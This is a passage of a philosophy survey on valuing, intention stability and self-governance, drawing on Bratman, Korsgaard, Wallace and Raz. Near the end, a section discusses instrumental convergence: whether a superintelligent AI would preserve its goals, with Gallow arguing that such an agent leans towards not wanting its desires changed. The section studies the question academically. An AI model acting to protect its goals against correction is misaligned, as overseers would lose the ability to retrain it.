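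Bratman's account is less convincing about feeling. Helm's executive, Martin, could adopt a policy of giving his family's interests great weight and follow it by coming home by six every evening, without taking any pleasure in it. If he also has some desire for their good, he seems to meet Bratman's conditions, but few people would say that he values his family in the way he hoped to. Conversely, the spurned father may have decided that his child's wishes will no longer count in his decisions, yet still lie awake over them. Bratman could say that the father cares about his child without valuing the child's good, but then his account would leave out much of what matters to people.

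### Why a policy speaks for the agent

A policy about reasons is a higher-order attitude, like the higher-order desires in Frankfurt's account. Watson had objected that those desires only add more desires to the conflict. Bratman agrees about desires but thinks policies are different, for reasons Mark Schroeder explains in his review of Bratman's 2007 collection *Structures of Agency* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

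The argument draws on John Locke's view that memory makes someone the same person as an earlier self. On this view, Mara is the child who first waded into the river partly because she remembers doing it. Modern followers of Locke allow other mental states to link a person's past and present, and Bratman emphasises intentions. When Mara intends on Monday to go on Saturday, her intention refers to what she herself will later do. A belief or desire can also last from Monday to Saturday, but it doesn't have to refer to the same person at another time. Bratman therefore distinguishes the continuity that any lasting attitude provides from connections that depend on such references.

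Policies about reasons form some of the longest connections in a person's life because they shape so many particular plans. Mara may turn down a job this year because of a policy she adopted in her twenties. Bratman concludes that when a policy of this kind guides her, she is guiding herself. This lets him explain self-government without imagining a little person in the head who chooses among her desires. It also fits *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (Bratman 2000), which describes the core features of human agency as reflecting on one's motives, making plans, and seeing oneself as acting over time.

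Millgram objects that Bratman gives no real argument that policies speak for a person because they hold her together. A book's cover holds it together, but what is printed on the cover may not be what the book says. A police force may hold a state together without being its spokesman. Millgram also imagines spending summer afternoons working out how he would weigh requests for donations if he were rich. He might add to these policies for years, have no wish to change them, and probably follow them out of inertia if the money came, but they would still be daydreams. Bratman could reply that these policies connect only the daydreams with one another, whereas Mara's policy coordinates her actual decisions. That seems a fair answer about fantasy, but it does not answer the police example, because the police force really does organise the state.

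Millgram uses another example to challenge the claim that no belief in the reason is necessary. Under some universities' honour codes, staff must assume that students have not cheated. A lecturer might reason from this assumption throughout a case, and refuse to depart from it, while being sure that the student did cheat. The policy controls his reasoning, but he is only pretending that the student is innocent. Someone could give weight to a consideration in the same way. Bratman requires that people not hold the policy merely because it is expedient, which excludes the most obvious such cases. Millgram replies that policies are useful mainly where judgements of value leave a choice open, so people usually adopt them partly because they need some policy or other.

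Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, raises a different difficulty about using personal identity to explain self-government. A pigeon that pecks seeds for an hour exists throughout the hour and benefits from the meal long afterwards, but it cares only about the seeds within reach. People can think about distant times but can make or revise decisions only in the present, and Ferrero argues that the passage of time alone threatens to alienate them from their earlier and later selves. Continuity does not remove this threat. People need to share a practical standpoint across time, and Ferrero thinks the kind of identity that unifies an agent arises together with this standpoint. If so, Bratman cannot base the authority of policies on an identity that already exists.

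### Valuing more than one judges good

Bratman wanted an account in which valuing can go beyond beliefs about what is good, because those beliefs often leave people undecided. Someone driving from Palo Alto to San Francisco can take either of two motorways, and their value may not settle which one to take. The same can be true of friendships and careers. People also give special weight to their own friends without thinking them better than other people's, which a policy can explain but a belief about value cannot.

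Schroeder accepts that valuing can rationally go beyond beliefs about value, but he doubts that Bratman has shown how it can rationally conflict with them. A parent may believe that the welfare of two other children is together worth more than her own child's, and still rationally value her own child's welfare more. On Bratman's account, she has a policy of giving it more weight. Schroeder asks why this policy is not irrational, given what she believes. A plausible answer is that she also believes parents are entitled to favour their own children, but this defends her policy by appealing to another judgement about what is appropriate, and Bratman's account was meant to work without one.

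Schroeder's other doubt is about reasoning that never mentions desires. A man bent on revenge may reason that he wants revenge and that a certain act would get it, or he may simply take revenge to be justified and reason from there. Bratman holds that a policy against treating the desire as a reason rules out both. But in the second case the man counts revenge itself as a reason, not his desire for it, so it isn't clear why a policy about the desire should stop him. Watson had similarly said that people deliberating about what to do think mostly about the options and not about their own desires.

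The natural fix is to make the policy about the consideration itself. Mara's policy would then be to count the plastic and the fish as reasons, rather than her wish for a clean river. This is closer to how people deliberate, and it still explains how valuing relates to reasons. It is less clear that it explains which of her desires Mara identifies with, the problem Bratman inherited from Frankfurt. Schroeder suspects that Bratman is using one psychological structure to explain too much, and that several may be involved.

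### The young man who changes his mind

Jean-Paul Sartre described a young Frenchman during the Second World War who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. On Bratman's account of valuing, the young man could value one cause above the other by adopting a policy of giving its needs more weight, without believing it was the better one. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) uses the example to ask what happens if the young man then changes his mind.

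Suppose the young man decides to stay with his mother, later reconsiders, and leaves to fight. Each time, he thinks the two values are non-comparable, meaning that neither outweighs the other and they are not exactly equal. Each choice therefore fits a value that he does not regard as outweighed, so Bratman accepts that the young man seems to govern himself at both times. But he argues that this switching, which he calls shuffling, makes the young man less self-governing across time.

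According to Bratman, governing oneself over time requires governing oneself at the relevant moments. Ulysses got safely past the sirens by having himself tied to the mast, but this prevented him from choosing while they sang. Bratman therefore counts it as self-management, not self-governance. The moments must also connect as stages of a plan do. An earlier plan should frame what the person thinks about later, and later decisions should fill it in. The young man breaks this connection when he shuffles.

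Some changes of plan don't have this effect. A law student may switch from criminal law to tort law while keeping her plan to earn a degree. If new information gives her conclusive reason to switch, continuing with criminal law would be stubborn. The young man might also keep a more general plan when he switches, such as a plan to give duties of loyalty their due. Bratman allows that this preserves some self-governance, but thinks the young man still loses some, because he could have kept his more specific plan too and still governed himself.

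Bratman's early defence of stable plans gives this verdict only limited support. It appeals to the time and effort that reconsidering takes, but the young man has already reconsidered. Millgram compares the problem to one facing utilitarians who recommend following rules. Following a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good looks like worship of the rule, and keeping a plan can look like worship of the plan in the same way.

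Bratman also considers an argument from the function of intentions. Part of that function is to settle questions in a way that ties a person's activity together over time, and self-governance over time consists partly in intentions doing this. Shuffling would then be a failure of self-governance. He came to think this argument inconclusive, because plans may have the function of tying activity together only while the person judges that the considerations strongly favour the plan, and the young man never judged that.

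### Acting together with oneself

Bratman compares one person acting at different times with several people acting together. His example is someone who decides how to answer certain questions at an interview that evening, and then answers them that way. The comparison also applies to Mara and Jonas if they agree to clear a stretch of riverbank.

| Mara and Jonas clear the bank together | Mara decides on Monday to clear it alone on Saturday |
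|---|---|
| Each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention | On Monday she intends to act through the intention she will have on Saturday, and on Saturday she intends to follow through on Monday's |
| Each intends to respond to the other and to make their detailed plans fit | She intends the details she adds on Saturday to fit those she settled on Monday |
| Each rightly believes that their intentions depend on each other to persist | On Monday she relies on still having the intention on Saturday, when she may know that she has it only because of Monday's decision |
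| Each believes they will succeed if the intentions last | At both times she believes she will succeed if her intention lasts |
| All of this is in the open between them | She is in a position to know all of this about herself |

Bratman says the parallel is only partial, and he does not think Mara is literally several people. Jonas and Mara can influence each other at the same time, but Mara on Saturday cannot affect what she did on Monday. Successive generations building a cathedral are a closer match. Bratman also disagrees with Edward McClennen's proposal that people strike a bargain with their future selves, because the earlier self will not be around to respond if the later one breaks the deal.

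The comparison shows what the young man gives up by switching, but it does less to explain why this matters for governing his own life. If Jonas leaves halfway through the morning to do something equally worthwhile, he and Mara are no longer acting together, but neither has lost control of their own life. Bratman answers that people who govern themselves over time have self-governance over time as one of their ends. He infers this from the way such people resist shuffling and temptation. This end favours staying with the mother but may not settle the choice, because two non-comparable options can remain non-comparable even when there is an extra consideration in favour of one. Bratman calls the resulting view "a modest plan conservatism" in *Rational Planning Agency*, a paper from the same year.

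Millgram doubts that many people have this end, or that they give it much priority. Readers of romances and thrillers enjoy the thought of losing control to passion or events. People have children and take jobs under capricious employers, and with mobile phones they rearrange their plans by the minute. Bratman at one point limits his discussion to people who care about governing themselves. Millgram replies that a battalion commander who muddles the means to an end his superiors have set seems irrational in just the same way as someone running her own life who makes the same mistake.

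Brunero, in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, objects that Bratman's emphasis on having a definite place to stand also counts against people who are doing nothing wrong. His example is Sally, who values philosophy and would find teaching it fulfilling, but also wants to earn enough in Silicon Valley to give a lot to charity. She identifies with both aims and is torn between them. Brunero thinks she could become a philosopher, succeed at it, and remain ambivalent without being irrational. Bratman's definition of valuing allows for part of this, since a policy of giving weight to philosophy is compatible with one of giving weight to charity. But Sally's ambivalence is a problem for his view if governing herself requires her to settle, once and for all, how the two compare.

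### Lives in segments

Millgram has a broader objection to the idea that lasting policies give a person's life its structure. He thinks human beings survive by specialising in one niche, such as a profession, and moving to another when circumstances change. Policies work well within a niche because its demands are fairly predictable. They are much less useful when someone has to leave it, because people can't prepare policies for situations they can't foresee.

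He imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in 1930s Germany whose policies are to follow his old supervisor's advice, ignore outlandish rumours, and keep politics out of career decisions. These policies may have served him well for years. Then he loses his post and has to wear a star, while his supervisor tells him that times will improve. The professor should abandon all these policies and flee, but nothing in them would lead him to do so.

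Bratman thinks policies can be revised. A person can use some of her policies to criticise others, and might gradually replace them all. Millgram accepts that people sometimes do this, but he thinks they can also discover that they were "wrong all the way down", including about what would be a good reason to change their minds. If the professor flees, he is thinking for himself more than ever, which Bratman's account does not explain. Millgram concludes that people typically have a separate spine of policies for each segment of life, and that they also need to be able to learn from boredom, frustration and other signs that something has gone wrong.

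This counts against treating the persistence of a policy as the mark of what someone values most deeply, but it does not refute Bratman, who offers his account as one model of self-government and leaves room for others. The professor's love of philosophy might survive the collapse of every policy he had about his career, or he might come to value something he had never thought about. Millgram also doubts that being satisfied with one's policies is as desirable as it looks. Children pick up inconsistent policies from parents, friends and television, and an adult who is changing for the better may have conflicting old and new policies for some time.

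### Stability without self-government

Bratman adds a condition about regret to his account of stable plans and tests it with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers a person a million dollars for forming the intention, at midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a day or two. If she forms the intention, she gets the money in the morning and keeps it whether or not she drinks. Since she knows that by noon she will have no reason to drink, it seems she cannot form the intention. Bratman points out that if she did drink, she would regret it. To coordinate her actions over time, she has to consider her attitude at the end of the plan as well as her attitude when she made it.

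Hinchman, in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, agrees that stable intentions depend on looking ahead to regret, but denies that the relevant regret is the regret a person actually expects. He imagines someone about to join a cult that will make her hate her parents. She still loves them and plans to spend a week with them first. She expects the cult to make her regret that week, but this doesn't stop her from forming a stable intention to visit them. Hinchman argues that in making the plan, she looks ahead to a point of view that makes sense to her now, even if she will never hold it.

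On Hinchman's account, an intention is stable when the person can trust it without having to imagine herself looking back with regret and asking what she was thinking. In *Receptivity and the Will* (2009), he also describes the difficulty of keeping to a decision in terms of trust. The hard part is to reopen deliberation when, but only when, the self that judged or intended was untrustworthy. This gives people a reason to keep their intentions that does not depend on what Hinchman calls Bratman's "metaphysical imperative" to maintain one's identity through time.

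Hinchman's main example against Bratman is an addict who has resolved to give up drugs but still makes careful plans to buy them. He arrives at his dealer's door and, as always, is frightened of the dealer. If he ran away from fear alone, without giving up his plan, he would be failing to carry out an intention he still had. Hinchman takes this to show that the plan is rationally stable even if it does not represent where the addict stands. If he is right, policies cannot get their authority from their stability, because a plan that someone disowns can be stable too. An observer who saw the addict overcome his fear week after week could reasonably conclude that he had a persistent goal, but would be wrong to conclude that he valued the drug.

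## Whether willing an end binds an agent to keep it: 1996 to 2025

Hinchman's addict carries out his plan week after week without endorsing it. Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the tradition of Kant, doubts that anyone can will an end in this detached way. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and later works, she argued that willing an end means committing oneself to it beyond the present moment. If she is right, acting on a whim, as Mara did in one version of her Saturday, is at best a defective kind of willing.

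### Giving up at every temptation

Philosophers generally agree that people ought to take the means to their ends, but few had asked why. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, looked for the answer in what it is to will an end. One of her arguments goes roughly as follows:

1. To will an end is to commit oneself to bringing it about, which is more than wanting it.
2. Other desires, as well as laziness and fear, will sometimes draw a person away from the end.
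3. Suppose that she gives it up every time this happens. She then pursues the end only while her desire for it is the strongest one she has.
4. Her desires, taking turns, therefore explain everything she does, and her will explains nothing.
5. So she never willed the end. She only wanted it from time to time.

Korsgaard illustrates this with Jeremy, an aimless student. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, describes him as always leaving one thing halfway through to start on another that has caught his attention.

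The argument is convincing about Jeremy, but it applies only to people who give in every time. Mara may have willed a clean river even if she stayed in bed one cold Saturday, and the argument doesn't settle how many such Saturdays would show that she hadn't. It also requires some resistance to temptation only for as long as a person has the end, which might be a single morning. The man who ran one marathon to win a bet resisted temptation on the way, so he willed to finish.

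Korsgaard also argues that someone who is going to hold out against temptation needs a better reason to give herself than that she wanted the end yesterday. She concludes that people who will an end must see it as something they have reason to pursue. Even a "heroic existentialist", who picks an end without thinking it good beforehand, must at least think that by choosing it he has given himself a reason. Later writers on commitment developed this idea. Korsgaard finally draws the stronger conclusion that there can be no requirement to take the means to one's ends unless there are also some ends that one is required to have.

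### Commitment without endorsement

R. Jay Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agreed with Korsgaard that people can choose independently of their desires, but denied that they must endorse what they choose. His main evidence was weakness of will, as when people turn on the television knowing that nothing is on and that they ought to go back to work. If choosing an act meant accepting that it was the best thing to do, nobody could choose what they judged to be worse.

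Korsgaard had explained weakness of will by saying that people can make an exception of the moment or the case. Wallace thinks this explanation fails however one understands it. If making an exception means judging that she may give in this time, the person is not acting against her judgement. If it means knowingly breaking a principle she accepts, she has made a choice without accepting any principle in its favour.

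Korsgaard could retreat to the claim that people must see at least something good in what they choose. Wallace grants that they usually do, but he imagines resolving in a spiteful mood to burn all his roommate's books without believing that this is good in any way. The idea attracts him, and he may even have the thought that it would be good, but he can have that thought without accepting it as true. Similarly, on the first warm day of term, a teacher can be drawn by the thought of a day at the beach without believing that its pleasures are any reason to skip class.

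Wallace uses the same example to answer another of Korsgaard's points. She argued that a choice belongs to a person only if the person could fail to carry it out, and that this presupposes a general principle to measure the failure against. Wallace replies that a plan is enough. If he forgets the cookbooks in the kitchen, he has failed to do what he resolved to do, and he can see that without a principle in favour of burning books. As he carries the books into the garden, he can also tell himself that he has resolved to burn them. This doesn't justify burning them, but he sees no reason why people should be unable to carry out intentions they can't justify. Someone might decide to buy a bottle of rum, think they shouldn't, find the first shop closed and the second out of stock, and keep looking.

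These examples seem right, but none involves an intention that lasts longer than an afternoon. Wallace accepts that such intentions are a poor basis for long-term plans. If he believes he should spend next Saturday at the office, it would be odd for him to say he intends to stay at home and watch the game, because he would be hoping not to act on that intention. He also admits he would almost certainly stop burning books if a football match on television caught his interest. By then the anger that made the plan attractive would have faded.

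It therefore seems that people can will an end without endorsing it, but rarely pursue it for long unless something else sustains the pursuit. Hinchman's addict has a craving that returns every week, and the council worker who clears litter has a wage. Years of pursuit are some evidence that a person endorses a goal, but only if an observer can rule out explanations like these.

### Reasons that cover only one case

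Korsgaard's second argument is about what she calls particularistic willing, in which a person acts for a reason that she takes to have no bearing on any other case. The fullest version is in *Self-Constitution*, her book of 2009. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, reconstructs the argument before criticising it. With its supporting steps filled in, it runs like this:

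1. People can step back from their desires and ask which of them to act on.
2. A person who answers this question must regard the choice as her own, and not as the outcome of a contest between desires that she merely watched.
3. She can do so only if she identifies with a principle of choice, which is something other than the desires themselves.
4. A principle of choice covers other cases like the present one.
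5. Someone who wills particularistically has no such principle, so she can identify only with whatever desire is moving her.
6. A being that identifies with each of its desires in turn is not an agent but "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".
7. So nobody can act as an agent while willing particularistically.

Korsgaard allows a person to treat a reason as provisionally universal, meaning that it covers every relevantly similar case unless there turns out to be a good reason why not. Suppose Mara treats the rubbish in the river as a reason to spend a free morning there. If she learns the next week that a spill has made the water dangerous, she can revise her view and say that rubbish is a reason to go only when the water is safe. She is still thinking in general terms, so she is not willing particularistically.

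Garnett first objects to the third step. A person may identify with a second-order desire to be moved by one of her desires. She already feels that this second-order desire represents her, so she need not see herself as a spectator. Korsgaard might say that if this person reflected for longer, she would come to see her second-order desire as one more force at work in her. But people can also step back from principles and wonder whether to endorse them. In practice they stop reflecting when they have to act, and rely on whatever principle or desire they identify with at that point. This objection is close to Watson's complaint about Frankfurt's hierarchy, except that Garnett directs it at principles.

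His other objection uses a case of Frankfurt's. A mother concludes that she has most reason to give her child up for adoption, but she cannot bring herself to sign the papers. She backs her desire to keep the child without changing her mind about the reasons. She isn't committed to wanting other mothers to do the same, or to doing so herself with a later child. Yet her decision expresses who she is, and it would be strange to deny that she is an agent.

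Korsgaard has a reply to a case like this. If the mother says "I am the one who acts on that desire", she can pick out the desire only as the one she is acting on now, so she is just saying that she acts on the desire she is acting on. Garnett answers that people can recognise something as a member of a kind and still want only that one. A child knows that his blanket is a blanket, but he wants no other, even one exactly like it. The mother can likewise describe her desire in general terms without having a general policy about desires of that sort. This seems right, and the mother's attachment is also deep and probably lifelong without depending on a principle.

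### General reasons and lasting ends

Even if Korsgaard's second argument succeeds, it shows only that Mara's reason must be one that could apply again. She might have gone to the river because she felt like being outdoors. In a similar example from Wallace, being in the mood for an action film gives a person a reason to see one. The principle is general, since it covers every evening when the person wants entertainment and is in that mood. But it gives no reason to see the film once the mood has passed, and Mara could live by such a principle for the rest of her life without going back to the river.

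Generality has more effect if her reason was the state of the river itself. Suppose that the following Saturday the river is just as dirty and Mara is just as free. She can count the river's state in favour of going again, point to some difference between the two Saturdays, or revise her principle for a reason. She can't treat the rubbish as a reason one week and not the next without explanation. This gives her reasons some stability, but not necessarily her goals. Sartre's young man could keep counting both his mother's needs and those of the Free French as reasons while switching back and forth between them. The student who comes home with new ideals every couple of months may have an argument for each change.

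Korsgaard wants more than generality. She compares a person to a country. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, only a private citizen has spoken, but if the foreign minister demands it, Canada has demanded it, because the country's constitution gives the minister that role. In her view, good principles unify a person in a similar way, so that what she does is the act of the whole person. A principle of following every whim would be general, but it would leave her as disunified as Jeremy.

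Garnett points out that this introduces a stricter standard. In the argument against particularistic willing, any self-chosen principle was enough to make someone an agent. Now the principle must also unify her, which needs its own argument, and Garnett finds that argument only implicit in the book. The stricter standard does help Korsgaard explain bad action, since it is hard to see how anyone could act badly if acting on principle is what makes someone an agent. She answers that an action can be defective and still be an action, just as a house with a leaking roof is a bad house but still a house. This requires a standard that people can meet to some degree. Unity allows for degrees, but there is no obvious middle ground between having a principle of choice and being a heap of impulses.

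Korsgaard addresses stability over time directly when she discusses Derek Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman. The nobleman is a socialist in his youth, but expects to become a conservative when he is old and rich. He draws up a plan to give away his land and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it, whatever he says later. Korsgaard asks why, if his wife can hold him to the plan, he can't do it himself. As Chappell explains her view, he has to decide now whether his later opinions would be justified, rather than merely predict them as he might predict someone else's. In doing so, he decides which of the two selves he really identifies with.

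This is good advice for the young man, but it does not bind the old one. If he has thought hard about land reform for forty years and found good reasons against it, Korsgaard's allowance for revision seems to let him change his mind. Her view restricts how he may change his ends, since it counts against drifting into conservatism because it is comfortable. Chappell also doubts that people should always be trying to unify themselves. Conflict is sometimes a rational response to values that conflict, and constantly unifying oneself would leave little time to be frivolous. In practice, people are frivolous without deciding to be, as Mara is when she acts on her whim.

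### Three ways to become coherent

If willing an end does not bind a person to keep it, the instrumental requirement to take the means might still do so. If a person intends an end and believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, rationality requires her to intend that means. Suppose Mara intends to clear the far bank on Saturday and believes that she can do so only if she books the council's boat by Thursday evening. When Thursday evening comes, she does not intend to book it. The requirement applies to the combination of attitudes, so she can become coherent by deciding to book the boat, giving up on the far bank, or ceasing to believe that she needs the boat.

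Many philosophers prefer to state the requirement so that an agent can meet it in any of three ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* (2023) explains why, using the example of a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that this depends on his intending to kill his rival. It would be absurd to conclude that he ought to intend the murder. The "wide-scope" reading requires only that he either intend the murder, give up the intention to stay in power, or give up the belief.

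The exits don't seem equally rational. If Mara persuades herself that she can wade across because she can't face making the phone call, that is wishful thinking. Some philosophers also say that a person who drops the end escapes the requirement rather than complying with it. Both points are objections to the wide-scope reading, which treats the three exits alike. But much depends on why a person takes an exit. Mara would be right to give up her belief about the boat if Jonas told her about a footbridge, and right to give up on reaching the far bank if she learned that kingfishers were nesting there. Her evidence and reasons probably determine whether an exit is a good one, and the instrumental requirement does not. If so, the requirement gives her no reason to prefer keeping the end.

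The ruler may also be psychologically unable to give up either his intention or his belief, in which case he can become coherent only by intending the murder. If he ought to be coherent, and people ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what they ought to do, then he ought to intend it. Bratman answers that people have a reason to be coherent only because they have a reason to govern themselves, and that someone who can't revise an end is not governing himself in that part of his life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a problem with this answer. A person who doesn't know that he can't revise an end may deliberate carefully before deciding on the means, which looks like self-government.

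Wallace wanted to explain why the requirement applies even to people who don't endorse their ends, since people can be clever at pursuing such ends, as when they put off work they believe they should be doing. His explanation rests on the beliefs that go with an intention. If Mara intends to clear the far bank, she must believe that she can. If she also believes that she can do so only if she intends to book the boat, and knows that she doesn't intend to, her beliefs are inconsistent. The same would be true of the book-burner who realised that he needed matches. On this account, people must be coherent about bad ends as well as good ones, but they can always restore coherence by giving up the end.

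Joseph Raz was sceptical that there is a special principle about means and ends. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, he observed that a murderer can't give himself a reason to poison someone just by making it his goal to kill them. Yet a murderer who fails to take the means to his end seems irrational in the same way as a good person who fails to take the means to theirs. In *Instrumental Rationality* (2005), a reply to his critics, Raz attributes this failure, when it is irrational, to a fault in a general capacity to respond to reasons. He therefore thinks no special principle is needed. People do have reasons to take the means to things worth doing, but these reasons come from the worth of the thing, not from anyone adopting it as a goal.

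Raz also argued against the view, which John Broome had once held, that people ought to be instrumentally coherent. If they ought to be, Raz said, then they have a reason to take each of the exits, since each would make them coherent. The ruler would then have a reason to intend the murder. Broome replied that this kind of inference yields reasons people don't have. A person with a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon could eat the lunch on the table or kill himself, and he plainly has no reason to kill himself. Raz was willing to say that he does, but that the reason is so heavily outweighed that it would be odd to mention it. The same could be said of the ruler's reason for murder, so this defence weakens Raz's own objection to Broome.

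Raz's remarks about time matter more for the stability of goals. Someone can intend to retire to the seaside in twenty years without yet intending any means. He can then drop the goal after ten years, having taken no step towards it, and have been rational throughout. Another of Raz's examples is a smoker who believes that stopping at once is the only way to give up, but is still working up the resolve to do it. Raz says that the smoker is not irrational, or not yet, even though he doesn't yet intend the means to his goal.

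Sergio Tenenbaum's theory, by contrast, ties instrumental requirements to what a person is already doing intentionally. Brunero objects that a person can be instrumentally irrational about an intention before she starts acting on it. Mara's failure to book the boat on Thursday seems to be such a case. The future retiree is different because nothing is due yet. A person can therefore hold a stable end for a decade without it showing in anything she does, and then lose it without violating any requirement.

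### The timing problem

The question of whether rational agents must keep their goals also arises in discussions of artificial intelligence. Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro argued that a superintelligent system would seek certain things whatever its ultimate goal was, because they would help it achieve almost any goal (the instrumental convergence thesis). One of these is preserving the goal itself, since an agent whose goal changes is less likely to achieve the old one.

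Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that this last claim is false. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. The convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality, since it is supposed to hold whatever an agent's ends are. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a friend's cake on Tuesday. Nobody had offered her cake on Monday, and by the time she refused some on Tuesday, eating it was no longer her goal. She therefore never failed to take a means that the goal required while she had it.

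Suppose that on Monday night Mara's only goal is to have as many bags of rubbish as possible taken out of the river by the end of the year. If she keeps this goal, 100 bags will come out. If she drops it, she will take up the guitar, and other volunteers will take out 10. Let sₜ be what happens on day t. Let V₀ be the number of bags that come out on a given day, which is that day's score by her Monday goal, and let Vₜ be the score by whatever goal she has on day t.

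| How to score her choice | Keep the goal | Drop the goal |
|---|---|---|
| By Monday's goal, over the whole year: the sum of V₀(sₜ) | 100 | 10 |
| By Monday's goal, on Monday night alone | 0 | 0 |
| By the goal she has on each day: the sum of Vₜ(sₜ) | 100 | Whatever she achieves on the guitar |

The standard argument for goal preservation relies on the first method. As *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* explains it, a system that aims only to maximise its utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, would never choose an action it expected to alter that function, because it would then stop maximising the score. By this method Mara loses 90 bags if she drops the goal, while by the second she loses nothing, but only because she ignores the future. The third method would, oddly, encourage an agent to switch to the easiest goal it could find.

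Southan denies that the timing argument depends on any of these methods. Abandoning a goal need not satisfy the agent at all. The argument is only that Mara doesn't fail at anything that is her goal at the time.

### The moment of dropping it

A natural objection is that Mara makes her mistake on Monday night. When she decides to drop the goal, she still wants the 100 bags and knows she won't get them unless she keeps it. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to an end she has at that moment, and she fails to take it.

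Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to make sure now that it will later lack the means to its end. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal when the failure comes. When Mara falls 90 bags short in December, the bags will no longer be her goal.

This reply makes too much depend on what happens later. Suppose that on Monday Mara throws away her only pair of gloves, knowing that she can't clear rubbish without them. On Tuesday a blow to the head makes her forget the river. She never falls short of a goal she has at the time, but throwing away the gloves was still irrational on Monday, because she knowingly defeated an end she had. If so, it should be equally irrational for her to swallow a pill on Monday night that she knows will remove her interest in the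 river by morning, because she still has the end when she swallows it.

If Mara instead thinks about the river on Monday night and simply stops intending to clear it, there may be no time when she has the end and acts against it. She has taken one of the three exits that the instrumental requirement permits. The timing argument therefore seems sound for direct changes of mind but unsound for acts that cause a change later. A defender of the first scoring method could say that changing one's mind is also an act, and that by Monday's goal it scores 10 against 100. But people usually give up an end because they lose interest or come to see it differently, not by choosing to do so from a list of options.

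In discussing the paper, Southan concedes that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so keeping one can be instrumentally rational and generally is. The argument shows at most that instrumental rationality does not prohibit giving up a goal, and it is not a prediction about what any agent will do.

### What an agent would probably choose

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tries to predict this using decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown. A function D assigns each possible outcome a number, which is higher the better that outcome would satisfy Sia's desires. Gallow treats these desires as a random sample from all possible ones. He assumes that an observer who knows nothing about Sia expects every outcome to satisfy it equally well, thinks each outcome is as likely to exceed that level by any given amount as to fall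 short by the same amount, and would learn nothing about Sia's desire for one outcome from its desire for another. Sia chooses the option with the highest expected value by its own desires.

In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then as likely to prefer one as the other. Gallow finds biases when there are more options or when one choice leads to another. By a bias, he means only that Sia is more likely to make a certain choice than it would be if every option were equally likely. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance and acts that give it more choices later on. It also leans towards preserving its desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and Gallow describes it as "somewhat more likely" not to want them changed. He does not find a bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

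A simplified case shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose that Sia must decide whether to keep its desires or change them, and that it will then choose between two outcomes, with a different pair available in each case. If it keeps its desires, it will pick the outcome it now prefers from the first pair. If it changes them, it will pick from the second pair by its new desires. Suppose also that Sia can predict this second pick, which is no better than a random draw by its present desires. Keeping its desires is then better unless the predicted outcome beats both outcomes in the first pair. Each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be the one Sia now likes best, so the odds are two to one in favour of keeping its desires.

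The odds fall short of certainty because Sia may most want something it can get only by changing its goal. In an extreme example from Gallow, Sia's only goal is to press the left button as many times as possible. Pressing it changes Sia's goal to pressing the right button as many times as possible, and pressing the right button changes the goal back. Sia still pursues its original goal best by pressing the left button, even though doing so changes that goal.

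Gallow's result is compatible with the timing argument, because an agent can be likely to do something that rationality does not require of it. The result also assumes that Sia judges the future by its current desires, which the timing argument does not settle. The assumption that desires are random is also strong. Gallow notes that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than any other thing it might have wanted, but he sets this worry aside.

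### Whether having a goal includes keeping it

Another possible reply to the timing problem is that keeping a goal is part of having one. Gandhi would presumably have refused a drug that made him willing to murder, and would not have been reassured to hear that he would no longer mind by the time he killed someone. If having a goal means caring about it as Gandhi cared about not killing, then nobody can calmly plan to drop a goal they still have.

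Southan uses a broader definition, on which a goal is an end that an agent intends to bring about, and an ultimate goal is one that it pursues for its own sake. Southan imagines an altruist, an egoist, and an AI whose ultimate goal is to destroy buildings, and sees no reason why any of them should protect a goal just because it is ultimate. Gandhi's opposition to murder may have features that other ultimate goals lack. Someone who believes that murder is wrong may have a reason not to become a murderer, but this reason comes from a moral belief rather than from means-rationality. Southan thinks it unwise to assume that a superintelligence would care about things as people do, since nobody knows what one would be like. Southan accepts that an AI resembling humans might well have preferences that it would protect, but this would be a fact about its preferences and would not follow from instrumental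 rationality alone.

The broader definition fits ends in general. Mara had, on a whim, the end of clearing the river for its own sake, and she did nothing wrong by losing it at one o'clock. The narrower definition fits caring as Frankfurt described it. If Mara cared about the river and felt her interest slipping, that would trouble her even if losing interest were not incoherent. It would trouble her because of what the river means to her, including how she feels when it is in danger and what she believes it deserves.

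## Valuing as a lasting pattern of emotion, belief and reasons: 1993 to 2026

Bratman's account of valuing leaves out what Mara feels when the river is in danger, and Smith's includes only what she believes about it. Other philosophers think that valuing combines feeling and belief with a readiness to act and deliberate in certain ways. Elizabeth Anderson proposed an early version of this view in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argued that valuing something means having a complex of favourable attitudes towards it, which affect what a person notices, feels, wants, thinks about and does.

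Anderson also argued that there are many ways of valuing. People love their children, respect their colleagues, admire a pianist and use a hammer, and each has its own standards. A man who opens his colleague's letters isn't respecting her, even if he is fond of her.

### Love and shared history

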